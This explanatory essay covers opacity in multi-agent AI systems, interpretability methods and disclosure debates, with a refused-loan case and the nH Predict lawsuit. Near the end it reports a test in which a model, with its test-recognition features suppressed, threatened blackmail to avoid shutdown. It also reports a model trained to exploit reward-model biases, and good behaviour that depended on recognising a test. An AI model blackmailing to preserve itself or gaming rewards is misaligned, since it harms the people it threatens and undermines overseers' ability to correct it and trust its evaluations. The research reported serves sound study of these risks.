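# Opacity in Multi-Agent AI Systems: What Is Inherent, What Is Designed, and What Regulators Can Inspect

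## What a multi-agent system does, and where it can be opaque

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass each other messages, instructions or results. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and run office workflows, and they have begun to combine several where a single agent is too slow or too general. When such a system produces a bad result, the people it affects often cannot learn why, and sometimes the people who run it cannot either. People often call such a system a "black box", a loose term that covers both what may be beyond anyone's understanding with present methods and what may be recorded in a log file that a company keeps to itself. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much of the opacity is a technical limit and how much follows from choices, and the answer affects what a regulator can reasonably demand.

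*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020), a legal study of automated decisions, defines opacity as the quality of being difficult to understand or explain. The definition does not specify who has this difficulty or where in the system it arises, and both depend on how the system works.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It converts the text into numbers and runs a long calculation on them to get a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text. Software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the parameters through an automated training process, which adjusts them until the model continues text well.

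On its own, a language model can only produce text. A developer turns it into an agent, which can pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools, by running it in a loop. The developer supplies instructions and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format (for a customer's record, for example), the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

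The model therefore never accesses the database directly. Every tool call passes through ordinary software, which can log the request, the result and the time. The computation that led to the request leaves no record that a person could read in the same way.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other usual parts. Memory is stored information that the model can consult, from earlier in the task or from outside it. Protocols are standard formats for communicating with tools and other agents. Many models also plan in words before they answer or act, and this written reasoning is called the chain of thought. The current version of the framework adds logging and controls (such as access limits and human approvals) to the core components of an agent.

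### Several agents on one task

IMDA describes three simple patterns for connecting agents: a sequence, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input; a supervisor, often called an orchestrator, that calls specialised agents much as it would call tools; and a swarm, in which agents work at the same time and pass work to each other as needed. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another.

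Anthropic's research feature, as the company described it in June 2025, follows the orchestrator pattern. A lead agent receives the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system truncates the model's working text if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents and gives each a part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to create more. A separate citation agent then searches the documents for the passage that supports each claim in the report. On the company's internal test, the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. It used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

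Handoffs lose information in both directions. A lead agent's instructions may be too thin. Anthropic reports that when a lead agent asked subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one explored the 2021 car-chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Subagents are meant to read a great deal and pass on little, and the lead agent does not see what they leave out. A single model has no such handoffs, so the multi-agent design adds this opacity, but the place where the text is lost is known.

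Random variation in output also makes multi-agent systems harder to audit, because an auditor who submits the same case again may see a different route and a different answer. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trust and risk in multi-agent systems, argues that this lack of repeatability hinders traceability, verification and compliance auditing. The argument is weaker for traceability. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent system's inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs, and it remains good evidence of the original run even if nobody can reproduce that run.

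Anthropic's engineers found that their agents behaved differently from run to run, even with identical prompts. When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, the team could not see whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor choice of source or a failing tool. Adding full tracing let them diagnose the failures and fix them systematically. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for the share of failures that tracing explained. Still, better records reduced an opacity that had seemed inherent in the agents, without any new insight into the models' parameters.

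### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a lender buys three agents from three companies and runs them in a fixed sequence. A self-employed applicant asks to borrow €12,000 over three years, with repayments of €400 a month.

The document agent reads her bank statements. It uses a tool to extract text from the scans, then adds up the deposits and hands over a short summary that gives her monthly income as €2,100. Her real income is €2,900. The agent mistook irregular client payments, worth €800 a month, for transfers between her own accounts, and the summary does not mention them.

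The policy agent receives the summary without the statements. It looks up the lender's policy, which caps total debt repayments at 40% of income, and queries a credit register, which returns existing repayments of €600 a month. With the new loan, repayments would total €1,000 a month, or 48% of the €2,100 income figure. The policy agent passes on only "affordability, fail". On the applicant's real income, the share would have been about 34%, and the application would have passed.

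The decision agent refuses the loan and writes the letter, which tells the applicant that her existing commitments are too high for her income. That reason follows from everything the agent received. Nobody at the lender reads the letter before it goes out.

Errors of this type can occur without three companies being involved. IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads later steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little. Company boundaries make the error harder to find. The three agents might communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for agents from different firms. Its public description, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, says it connects "opaque agentic applications" and lists as a benefit that agents can work together without exposing their internal state, memory or tools. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* includes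 collaboration without shared memory, tools or context in a design principle. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives data privacy and intellectual property as the reasons.

The omitted deposits may thus still be in the document agent's memory, where neither of the other suppliers can look. IBM says that agents need not reveal their inner workings, which leaves the companies free to reveal them by agreement. Without such an agreement, the lender has no white-box access, meaning it cannot inspect the inside of a system that another organisation runs. IMDA warns that this makes it harder to test for and anticipate the range of possible outcomes.

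### Six places to ask why

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her. There are at least six layers at which someone could answer.

The lowest level consists of the internal numbers of the document agent's model, its parameters and intermediate values, where something led it to label the €800 a "transfer". The next level is the written reasoning. The agent may have noted, before it wrote the summary, that the payer's surname matched the applicant's. Such a note is easy to read, but whether it reflects what produced the output, a property researchers call faithfulness, has to be tested by experiment. The third level is the messages between agents, in which one agent reported €2,100 and the next reported a fail. The fourth is the tool calls. The credit register returned €600, and the text-extraction tool may have garbled a payer's name. The fifth is the sources used, here the bank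 statements and whichever version of the lending policy the second agent consulted. Linking a statement in an output to the document said to support it is called source attribution.

The sixth layer consists of the lender's own decisions and contains no AI. The lender set the cap at 40%, gave the second agent a summary instead of the statements, bought from three suppliers and let refusals go out without a person reading them. Chesterman observes that when public bodies tune an algorithm, they make political choices as well as technical ones, and that the balance between false positives and false negatives determines who bears the risk of error. The same is true for a lender that would rather refuse a good customer than accept a bad one.

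An answer that is correct at one layer can be useless at another. The refusal letter describes the messages accurately, but to contest the decision, the applicant needs to see the summary and the statements side by side. This doesn't require interpreting the model's parameters. An engineer at the document agent's supplier who wants to prevent similar mistakes may well have to examine a lower layer, such as those parameters.

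### Two typologies of opacity

Before agents of this kind existed, Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) explains the paper for general readers. The first form is deliberate secrecy, which owners defend by saying that the algorithm is a valuable trade secret or that people would game it if they knew how it worked. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people could not read a company's code even if the company published all of it. The third comes from the scale and nature of machine learning, in which a system forms its own rules from enormous numbers of examples, and its logic does not match human ways of reasoning.

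Chesterman divides opacity similarly and offers remedies for each form. A court can order disclosure where opacity is proprietary. Experts can explain a system that is opaque only because it is complex. Natural opacity, which he attributes to some deep learning methods, may call for new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation, or keeping machines out of certain decisions.

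Two of his cases show that secrecy and technical difficulty have little to do with each other. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a few facts, including age, age at first arrest and education, much as an insurer estimates accident risk. But the company that makes COMPAS treats the formula as a trade secret. When a Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores in sentencing him to six years in prison, Loomis could not examine how the program had reached them. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its programmers could not explain how it arrived at its strategies, even though they had access to everything in the program.

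The two typologies differ on how to classify systems built by many contributors. Philosophical Disquisitions, following Burrell, counts sprawling ecosystems of code from large teams as intrinsic opacity, along with machine learning. Chesterman classifies systems to which different stakeholders have added over time under complexity, and holds that in principle someone can explain them. The difference matters in practice because a multi-agent system is almost by definition assembled this way. Chesterman's classification fits the refused loan better, since an expert with all three traces could read them in order and find the missing €800. In a swarm of several hundred agents, the same expert might be overwhelmed by the number of traces. Chesterman notes the paradox that a large amount of available information can create an illusion of transparency.

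Applied to the loan, the forms fall on the layers as follows.

| Layer | Burrell's form | Chesterman's form | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers | Machine learning, behind secrecy | Natural, behind proprietary | The supplier keeps the parameters private; with them, an outsider would have billions of numbers and no ready reading |
| Written reasoning | Secrecy | Proprietary | The supplier may store the text and not pass it on |
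| Messages between agents | Secrecy | Proprietary | Each supplier sees only its own handoffs |
| Tool calls | Secrecy, technical illiteracy | Proprietary, complex | The logs exist in formats that a specialist can read |
| Sources used | Secrecy, in part machine learning | Proprietary, in part natural | The policy is an internal document; whether a given passage shaped the output is a harder question |
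| The lender's own decisions | Secrecy | Proprietary | People made them and can state them |

Secrecy appears in every row, partly because the example involves three suppliers. The row for written reasoning fits the typologies worst, because neither covers a system that gives its reasons in plain language but might be wrong about how the text was produced.

### A scale from inherent to imposed

Both typologies sort opacity by cause. A regulator also needs to know what it would take to remove the opacity, and a four-point scale is more useful for that.

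1. A limit under any design. No system that does the task at all could avoid the opacity, whatever its builders spent.
2. A limit at today's performance. More legible designs are available, but the known ones do the task markedly worse.
3. Avoidable at a stated cost. A known design of comparable capability removes or reduces the opacity, and someone can name the price in computing, storage, delay or privacy.
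4. Imposed by withholding. The information exists, and whoever holds it declines to hand it over.

Opacity at the first two points is inherent, meaning that no known design of comparable capability avoids it. Opacity at the other two is designed, meaning that a different choice of architecture, training, logging or disclosure would remove or reduce it, with trade-offs that can be stated.

Without the words "comparable capability", almost any opacity would count as avoidable, since the lender could go back to clerks, or to what Chesterman calls a decision tree, a fixed set of rules that is transparent even where it is complex. That is a serious option for part of the loan assessment. Comparing repayments with 40% of income is arithmetic, and a short conventional program would do it as well as any agent. A language model is worth using to read an applicant's untidy bank statements.

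Each point also needs its own kind of proof. A claim that a limit holds under any design needs an argument that covers designs nobody has built. A claim that a limit holds at today's performance rests on a comparison between systems, and a better system can overturn it. A claim that opacity is avoidable needs a working example and an account of the trade-offs, which are not always financial. Anthropic, for example, monitors its agents' decision patterns without monitoring the contents of individual conversations, giving up some visibility to protect users' privacy. A claim that information is being withheld only needs proof that the information exists and who has it.

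The sources disagree about whether the opacity of machine learning is inherent. Chesterman describes some deep learning methods as impossible to explain in terms that humans can comprehend, which comes close to saying that no design could make them transparent. Philosophical Disquisitions describes one possible solution, a redesign that does not rely on intrinsically opaque mechanisms, but calls it difficult. If such a redesign exists and performs as well, the opacity is avoidable; if it performs worse, the opacity is, for now, necessary for the better performance.

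Different layers of one system can be opaque for different reasons. If the lender refuses to disclose its 40% cap, it imposes that opacity by withholding information. The loss of the €800 at the first handoff was avoidable, because the policy agent could have received the full statements, though this would have used more tokens and given a second company access to the applicant's bank records. The opacity about why the document agent's model mistook client payments for transfers is, on present knowledge, at best a limit at today's level of performance.

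These positions can also change over time. Suppose the document agent's supplier deletes its traces after a day. Until then, the supplier is withholding the explanation. Once the traces are deleted, it has no explanation left to provide, and an outside auditor would find a gap that looks just like a technical limit.

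## The view that opacity is inherent

People who hold that opacity is inherent claim that part of a multi-agent system's conduct would have no explanation a person could follow, even if every supplier published everything it had. Chesterman takes this position on some deep learning methods, and *Living with Opaque Technologies* (Cacciatori, Fenoglio and Kazim, 2023) holds that AI systems in general have some inherent opacity.

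Four arguments support the view. Two concern the inside of a single model, one concerns the interaction between agents, and one concerns the length of the records. Each could show that a system cannot be explained at all, or only that it cannot be explained completely. The first conclusion would give a regulator a reason to keep agents out of important decisions, while the second would still allow the regulator to ask for a partial explanation.

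### Rules that nobody wrote

A programmer who writes a lending rule knows the rule before the computer applies it. Nobody writes the rules in a language model, and training produces whatever procedure it follows as a by-product. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by Anthropic about its research on Claude, says that the model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". On this argument, there may be no rule by which the lender's document agent labelled €800 a transfer, only a very large number of small influences fitted to examples.

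Cacciatori and colleagues add an argument that draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. If every human decision rests partly on tacit knowledge, total transparency is unlikely even between people. They see a counterpart in trained networks, called mechanistic tacit knowledge, that is spread across the network and that humans cannot directly observe or manipulate. Their example is a robot that rides a bicycle. Its engineers can state the algorithm they programmed, but the riding also depends on processes they cannot access. They conclude that some aspects of AI decisions may stay opaque permanently.

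In its strongest form, this argument applies equally to a human loan officer. Lenders have long employed people who could not fully explain why an applicant seemed unreliable but could still give reasons that the applicant could check. Cacciatori and colleagues do not dispute this, and they recommend counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In the refused loan, one true counterfactual is that the policy agent would have passed the application with a monthly income of €2,500. The applicant earns €2,900, so she would see at once that something was wrong, without anyone looking inside a model.

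The claim that humans cannot observe or manipulate what happens in the network is an empirical one, and later research has partly overtaken it.

### Circuit tracing

Neurons, the small units that do a network's calculations, are hard to interpret individually. Each one usually takes part in many unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, gets around this by studying a stand-in for the model.

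The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using features, units that are mostly inactive and often match a concept a person can name, such as Texas. They put these features in place of the neurons to make a replacement model. For one prompt and one output token, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and show the result in a diagram called an attribution graph. They remove the graph's weakest parts, label the features and group similar ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test it on the original by suppressing or adding features there and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

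*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not only recalling a memorised answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used both a two-step inference and a shortcut.

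The same study found that when the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible rhyme word were often active before the second line began, and that changing those features changed the line. It found such features in about half the poems examined.

Nobody wrote a rule for the model to find the state and then its capital, yet the researchers found something close to one. The strong form of the argument from training therefore fails, because a trained network can contain a procedure that people can read. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, where scientists use experiments to explain organisms that evolved without a written plan.

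A weaker form of this view is still defensible, because the explanation has to be discovered and the search often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warn that this share is difficult to quantify precisely. Their published examples come from the successes. For the other three quarters, nobody knows whether a better tool would find a readable procedure or none exists. This limit of present methods does not establish that opacity is unavoidable under every design.

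### The size of a full explanation

The next argument accepts that a model has internal structure but holds that there is too much of it. Lindsey and colleagues describe massive complexity as their most consistent finding, even in simple contexts. They think only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Their pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, with a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many to interpret at once. Researchers get the simple account of Dallas, Texas and Austin only after grouping and simplifying the graph further.

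Each graph also covers only one token. When the method works, according to Lindsey and colleagues, an analyst usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, and checking it can take longer. If the document agent's summary ran to 200 tokens, tracing it at 90 minutes per token would take 300 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that tracing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning will require better methods, and perhaps AI help in interpreting the results.

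The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a similar point about computer simulations, of which "no human can examine and justify every element". This is hard to dispute as an argument against complete explanation, and better engineering would not remove the problem. But it applies equally to weather models, and people do explain weather forecasts. The argument only rules out explaining every element. An engineer investigating the refused loan might need just one graph rather than 200, for the token at which the agent produced the label "transfer".

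This selection is safe only if the omitted parts do not matter, and circuit tracing has known gaps. In a test on a small model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret those terms, and the replacement may still produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

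The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, so a graph can show which information moved without showing why. If the document agent gave too much weight to a payer's surname, the graph might not show the reason.

### Concepts that a model does not write down

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method that does not attempt a full graph. It looks only for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so.

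A model processes text in layers. At each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer updates. The researchers calculate how a small change in the vector at an intermediate layer would change the vectors at the final layer, for the same position and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_intermediate)

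Here h stands for the vector, and J is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Multiplying an intermediate vector by J and applying the model's usual last step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, gives a ranked list of the words that the vector would tend to make the model produce at some point, on average across contexts. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the internal state that a few such word patterns can describe the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

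One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such replacements redirected the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

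Another experiment bears on the argument from size. The researchers used a different method to build a representation of the unspoken step, then split it into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger part changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. An explanation can therefore omit most of the numbers without omitting most of what affects the answer.

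This result comes from short factual questions with known intermediate steps, and other tasks do not depend on the J-space in the same way. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that removing the most active J-space contents reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero but left fluency and simple fact-finding roughly intact. If labelling a bank payment is similarly routine for the document agent, the lens might not reveal why the agent chose a particular label.

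Gurnee and colleagues state several other limits. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. The researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists or predict which tasks will use the J-space. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a model with harmful plans.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, so outside checks are important. At the company's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues provide some in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters are public. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many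 false alarms.

### Interaction between agents

Even a perfect account of each agent might not explain what several agents do together. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about the features inside a single model, where listing them is not enough without knowing how they interact. Agents interact through messages, and the number of routes that information can take grows very quickly as agents are added.

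Suppose each of n agents can send one message to every other agent in each round. A piece of information starts with one agent and moves to another in each round. Over r rounds, it can take (n − 1)^r different routes, while the agents send at most n(n − 1)r messages.

| Agents | Rounds | Messages at most | Possible routes from one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 256 |
| 10 | 5 | 450 | 59,049 |
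| 10 | 10 | 900 | 3,486,784,401 |

Nobody could examine 3.5 billion routes before a system runs, but the trace of a completed run contains at most 900 messages. An engineer can test whether a message mattered by changing it and rerunning the system from that point.

Agents' outputs vary at random, so the engineer has to repeat each test. Some messages may also matter only in combination, and 900 messages form 404,550 pairs. In a large system where every agent can contact every other, engineers probably can't fully trace which agents influenced which.

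But the number of routes depends on the architecture. The lender's three agents work in a fixed sequence, so there is only one route from the bank statements to the letter, and explaining each agent in turn explains the refusal. The argument from interaction therefore applies to some multi-agent systems and hardly at all to others.

### Records too long to read

The last argument is that the record is too long for people to read. Anthropic's research system allowed an agent up to 200,000 tokens of working text. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Ten such agents would produce a hundred hours of reading in a single run, and a busy company may run its system thousands of times a day. A supplier could disclose everything without the regulator learning much, which is the illusion of transparency that Chesterman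 describes.

This limits how much of the record a person can read, but an explanation may need only a small part of it. In the refused loan case, an investigator who knew to compare the summary with the bank statements would find the error in minutes.

Software can search a long record for known problems, so the argument is stronger for faults that nobody has thought to look for. A language model could summarise the record and might notice unexpected faults, but the investigator would then have to trust another model's choice of what to leave out.

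### Whether a partial explanation is enough

The arguments for this view give good reason to think that complete explanations are often unattainable, but much less reason to think that nothing can be explained. Critics reply that partial explanations still count as explanations, and some research on model internals supports them.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The unmodified model never resorted to blackmail. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Anthropic concludes that the original good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test. The researchers had explained only a fraction of the computation,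 but they learned that the test result was less reassuring than it looked.

Those who hold that opacity is inherent answer that a partial account can mislead, because its reader cannot tell what is missing. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate".

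An engineer who found the features for reward-model biases might have blamed the answer on them alone. In the graph, those features had a fairly weak influence, and features for ordinary cooking had a stronger one. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Each finding is accurate, but an engineer who knew only one of them could try to fix the wrong thing.

The same risk exists in the case of the refused loan, and seeing it doesn't require research on model internals. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her existing repayments had been €160 a month lower. She might then spend a year paying off debts and never learn that the summary left out €800 of her monthly income. A counterfactual about her income would expose the error.

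A search that finds nothing can also mislead, because it is only weak evidence that there is no problem. Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss computation that matters for safety. Researchers do have good evidence about a particular case when they find a cause and confirm it by changing the model.

The usefulness of a partial explanation also depends on its purpose. Chesterman points out that medicine accepts treatments whose mechanism is unclear if trials show that they work, while a court's decision depends on its reasons. An engineer at the document agent's supplier can use a confirmed cause of one labelling error, even if other causes remain unknown. A regulator who wants assurance that an agent has no hidden objective needs a much fuller explanation, because the objective could lie in the unexplained part.

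## The view that opacity is chosen

Those who think opacity is chosen focus on the people who build, buy and run a system. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people chose it for a purpose and had reasons to think it would serve that purpose. They can record those reasons for others to check. When the people affected by a system cannot find out how it works, Kroll attributes this to the power of those who control it.

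### Purpose and results

Kroll borrows the terms "intensional" and "extensional" from formal logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives the rule for belonging to it, while an extensional definition lists its members. By analogy, intensional understanding of software covers what the designers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected and how they checked that it works. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Neither kind of understanding requires following the computation behind a particular output.

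Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) describe a case in which a model's purpose explained its results. American hospitals used the model to select patients for extra care, and it recommended White patients over sicker Black patients. The developers had defined patients with high needs as those with high costs, and American hospitals spend less on Black patients. Someone who knew both facts could have predicted the bias without seeing the model's parameters.

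The formula behind the reoffending score COMPAS is secret, but outsiders could still find a flaw by studying its results. According to Kroll, the news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Nobody had reported this fairness problem before ProPublica's audit.

An intensional review of the refused loan would examine why the lender gave the policy agent a summary instead of the bank statements. An extensional review would compare summaries with statements for a few hundred applicants. Either might show that the document agent understates irregular incomes, but neither would explain why the model misread these particular payments.

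Kroll does not see this as a great loss. He warns that explanations of single decisions can be "just-so" stories, because a system can produce a plausible explanation even for a wrong answer, and people tend to trust answers from machines. He would rather have operators show that a system is fit for its purpose. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. The correlation could be strong, but dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy, so a careful reviewer should reject the model even if it can be explained clearly.

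He also treats irreproducible results as a choice, because engineers can make even systems that use randomness exactly repeatable. To repeat a run of its agents, the lender would need to have stored the random choices, the model versions and every tool result, since the credit register may have changed after the original run. This would require engineering time and storage.

However, Kroll's idea of a choice is broader than designed opacity, because it also covers cases where no readable model performs as well. He may therefore be right about who is responsible without showing that the opacity was avoidable.

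### Whose interests secrecy serves

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why an organisation might choose opacity even if it harms other people. In economics, a principal relies on another party, the agent, whose interests may differ from the principal's. The agent here is a person or an organisation, not a language model. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and those who develop or deploy a decision system as the public's agents. They explicitly count AI systems that carry out sequences of decisions on their own as decision systems.

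The lender, for example, wants few bad loans and low costs. The public also wants creditworthy people to be able to borrow. When the lender wrongly refuses someone, it loses some interest income, but the applicant bears most of the harm. Secrecy makes the mistake hard to discover.

Cofone and Strandburg would start with disclosures that reveal little about a system's design: its error rates, the balance between wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and the differences between groups. A strongly lopsided pattern would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the organisation would have to justify the pattern or reveal more. The pattern would not prove misconduct, because a lender, for example, may accept extra wrong refusals when one bad loan costs more than one good loan earns.

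Wrong refusals are also difficult to count. The lender's records show which borrowers defaulted, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. The lender would have to check a random sample of refusals by hand, comparing each summary with the bank statements. This would take staff time, but it would reveal errors like the missing €800 without requiring access to any model.

### Gaming and trade secrets

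Organisations often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold together:

- The system relies on an imperfect proxy, a stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
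- The change makes people look more eligible without making them so.

If the lender published its 40% cap, applicants could pay off debts to get below it. Their loans would then be more affordable, so the last condition would fail. But suppose the document agent excludes deposits from anyone who shares the applicant's surname. An applicant who knew this could send her savings to a friend with a different surname, who would pay them back as apparent income. All four conditions would hold, and the lender would have a reason not to publish the rule, though it could still show it to an auditor.

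Secrecy may not prevent manipulation. FOTRES, a risk assessment tool for offenders, is perhaps simple enough to understand, but its owner keeps the inner workings private. One defence of this secrecy is that it prevents manipulation, but *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* argues that people can manipulate a private model using only what they know of its inputs and outputs.

The argument for trade secrecy is that companies will not invest in systems that competitors can copy. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a public body develops its own system or pays a supplier to build one, because the public has already paid for the investment. They take it more seriously for off-the-shelf products, which would include the lender's three agents.

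Trade secrecy normally has limits because competitors may take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. They can rarely do either with a decision system, because its decisions are scattered among many people and the operator may be the only one with the data. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the original investment warrants. Buyers may also be unable to judge the system's quality even after using it, so competition does not reliably reward the better product.

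These arguments do not require suppliers to publish their models. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), suggests giving the public aggregate performance figures, regulators detailed validation studies, and independent auditors access to code under non-disclosure agreements. He would ask a reluctant supplier what a specific disclosure would endanger. That is a fair question for a company that withholds error rates or hides its model's chain of thought.

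### nH Predict

Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a predictive tool rather than an agent system. It estimates how long older patients will need care after a hospital stay. The American insurer UnitedHealth bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, in 2020. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and projects the number of days of care. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that the company says the tool considers cognition, mobility and the ability to perform daily activities, and is not generative AI.

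Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool to cut off care that patients still needed. The patients were covered by Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme for older Americans. UnitedHealth says that medical directors make all coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The court has not yet decided the case.

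The best-known figures in the case come from sources of very different kinds.

| Subject | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Target for staff | Keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction | Press investigation by STAT, as Cofone reports it |
| Denial rate for care after hospital stays | More than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019 | Finding by Senate majority staff |
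| Patients who appealed | About 0.2% | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| Appealed denials reversed | About 90% | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| Appealed denials reversed, for requests that naviHealth processed | 97% | Federal investigators, as HEALTH CARE un-covered reports |

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It does not establish the tool's "error rate", although the lawsuit presents it that way and social media posts have repeated the claim. If 10,000 patients received denials, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overall reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in 2023, so a high reversal rate is not unique to this tool.

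The Senate figure covers far more decisions, but it does not isolate the tool's effect. Axios (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose each year while the insurer was introducing automated processes, so nH Predict may have been only one cause of the increase. Even so, a doubling of denials would have justified an investigation. As Cofone points out, the company could have disclosed its denial, appeal and reversal rates without revealing any code.

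In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth on 9 March 2026 to produce its policies and training materials for claims from skilled nursing facilities, documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, and documents about the tool's design, including whether the company meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, government investigations, the work of its AI review board, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommend coverage. Many of the records go back to 2017.

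The court refused the plaintiffs access to the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. It was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. Cofone cites the order as an example of disclosure matched to the need for oversight, but it is weaker evidence against the trade-secret defence, because UnitedHealth objected mainly that the requests were irrelevant or too burdensome. Plaintiffs challenging the tool's accuracy might well need the data and rules.

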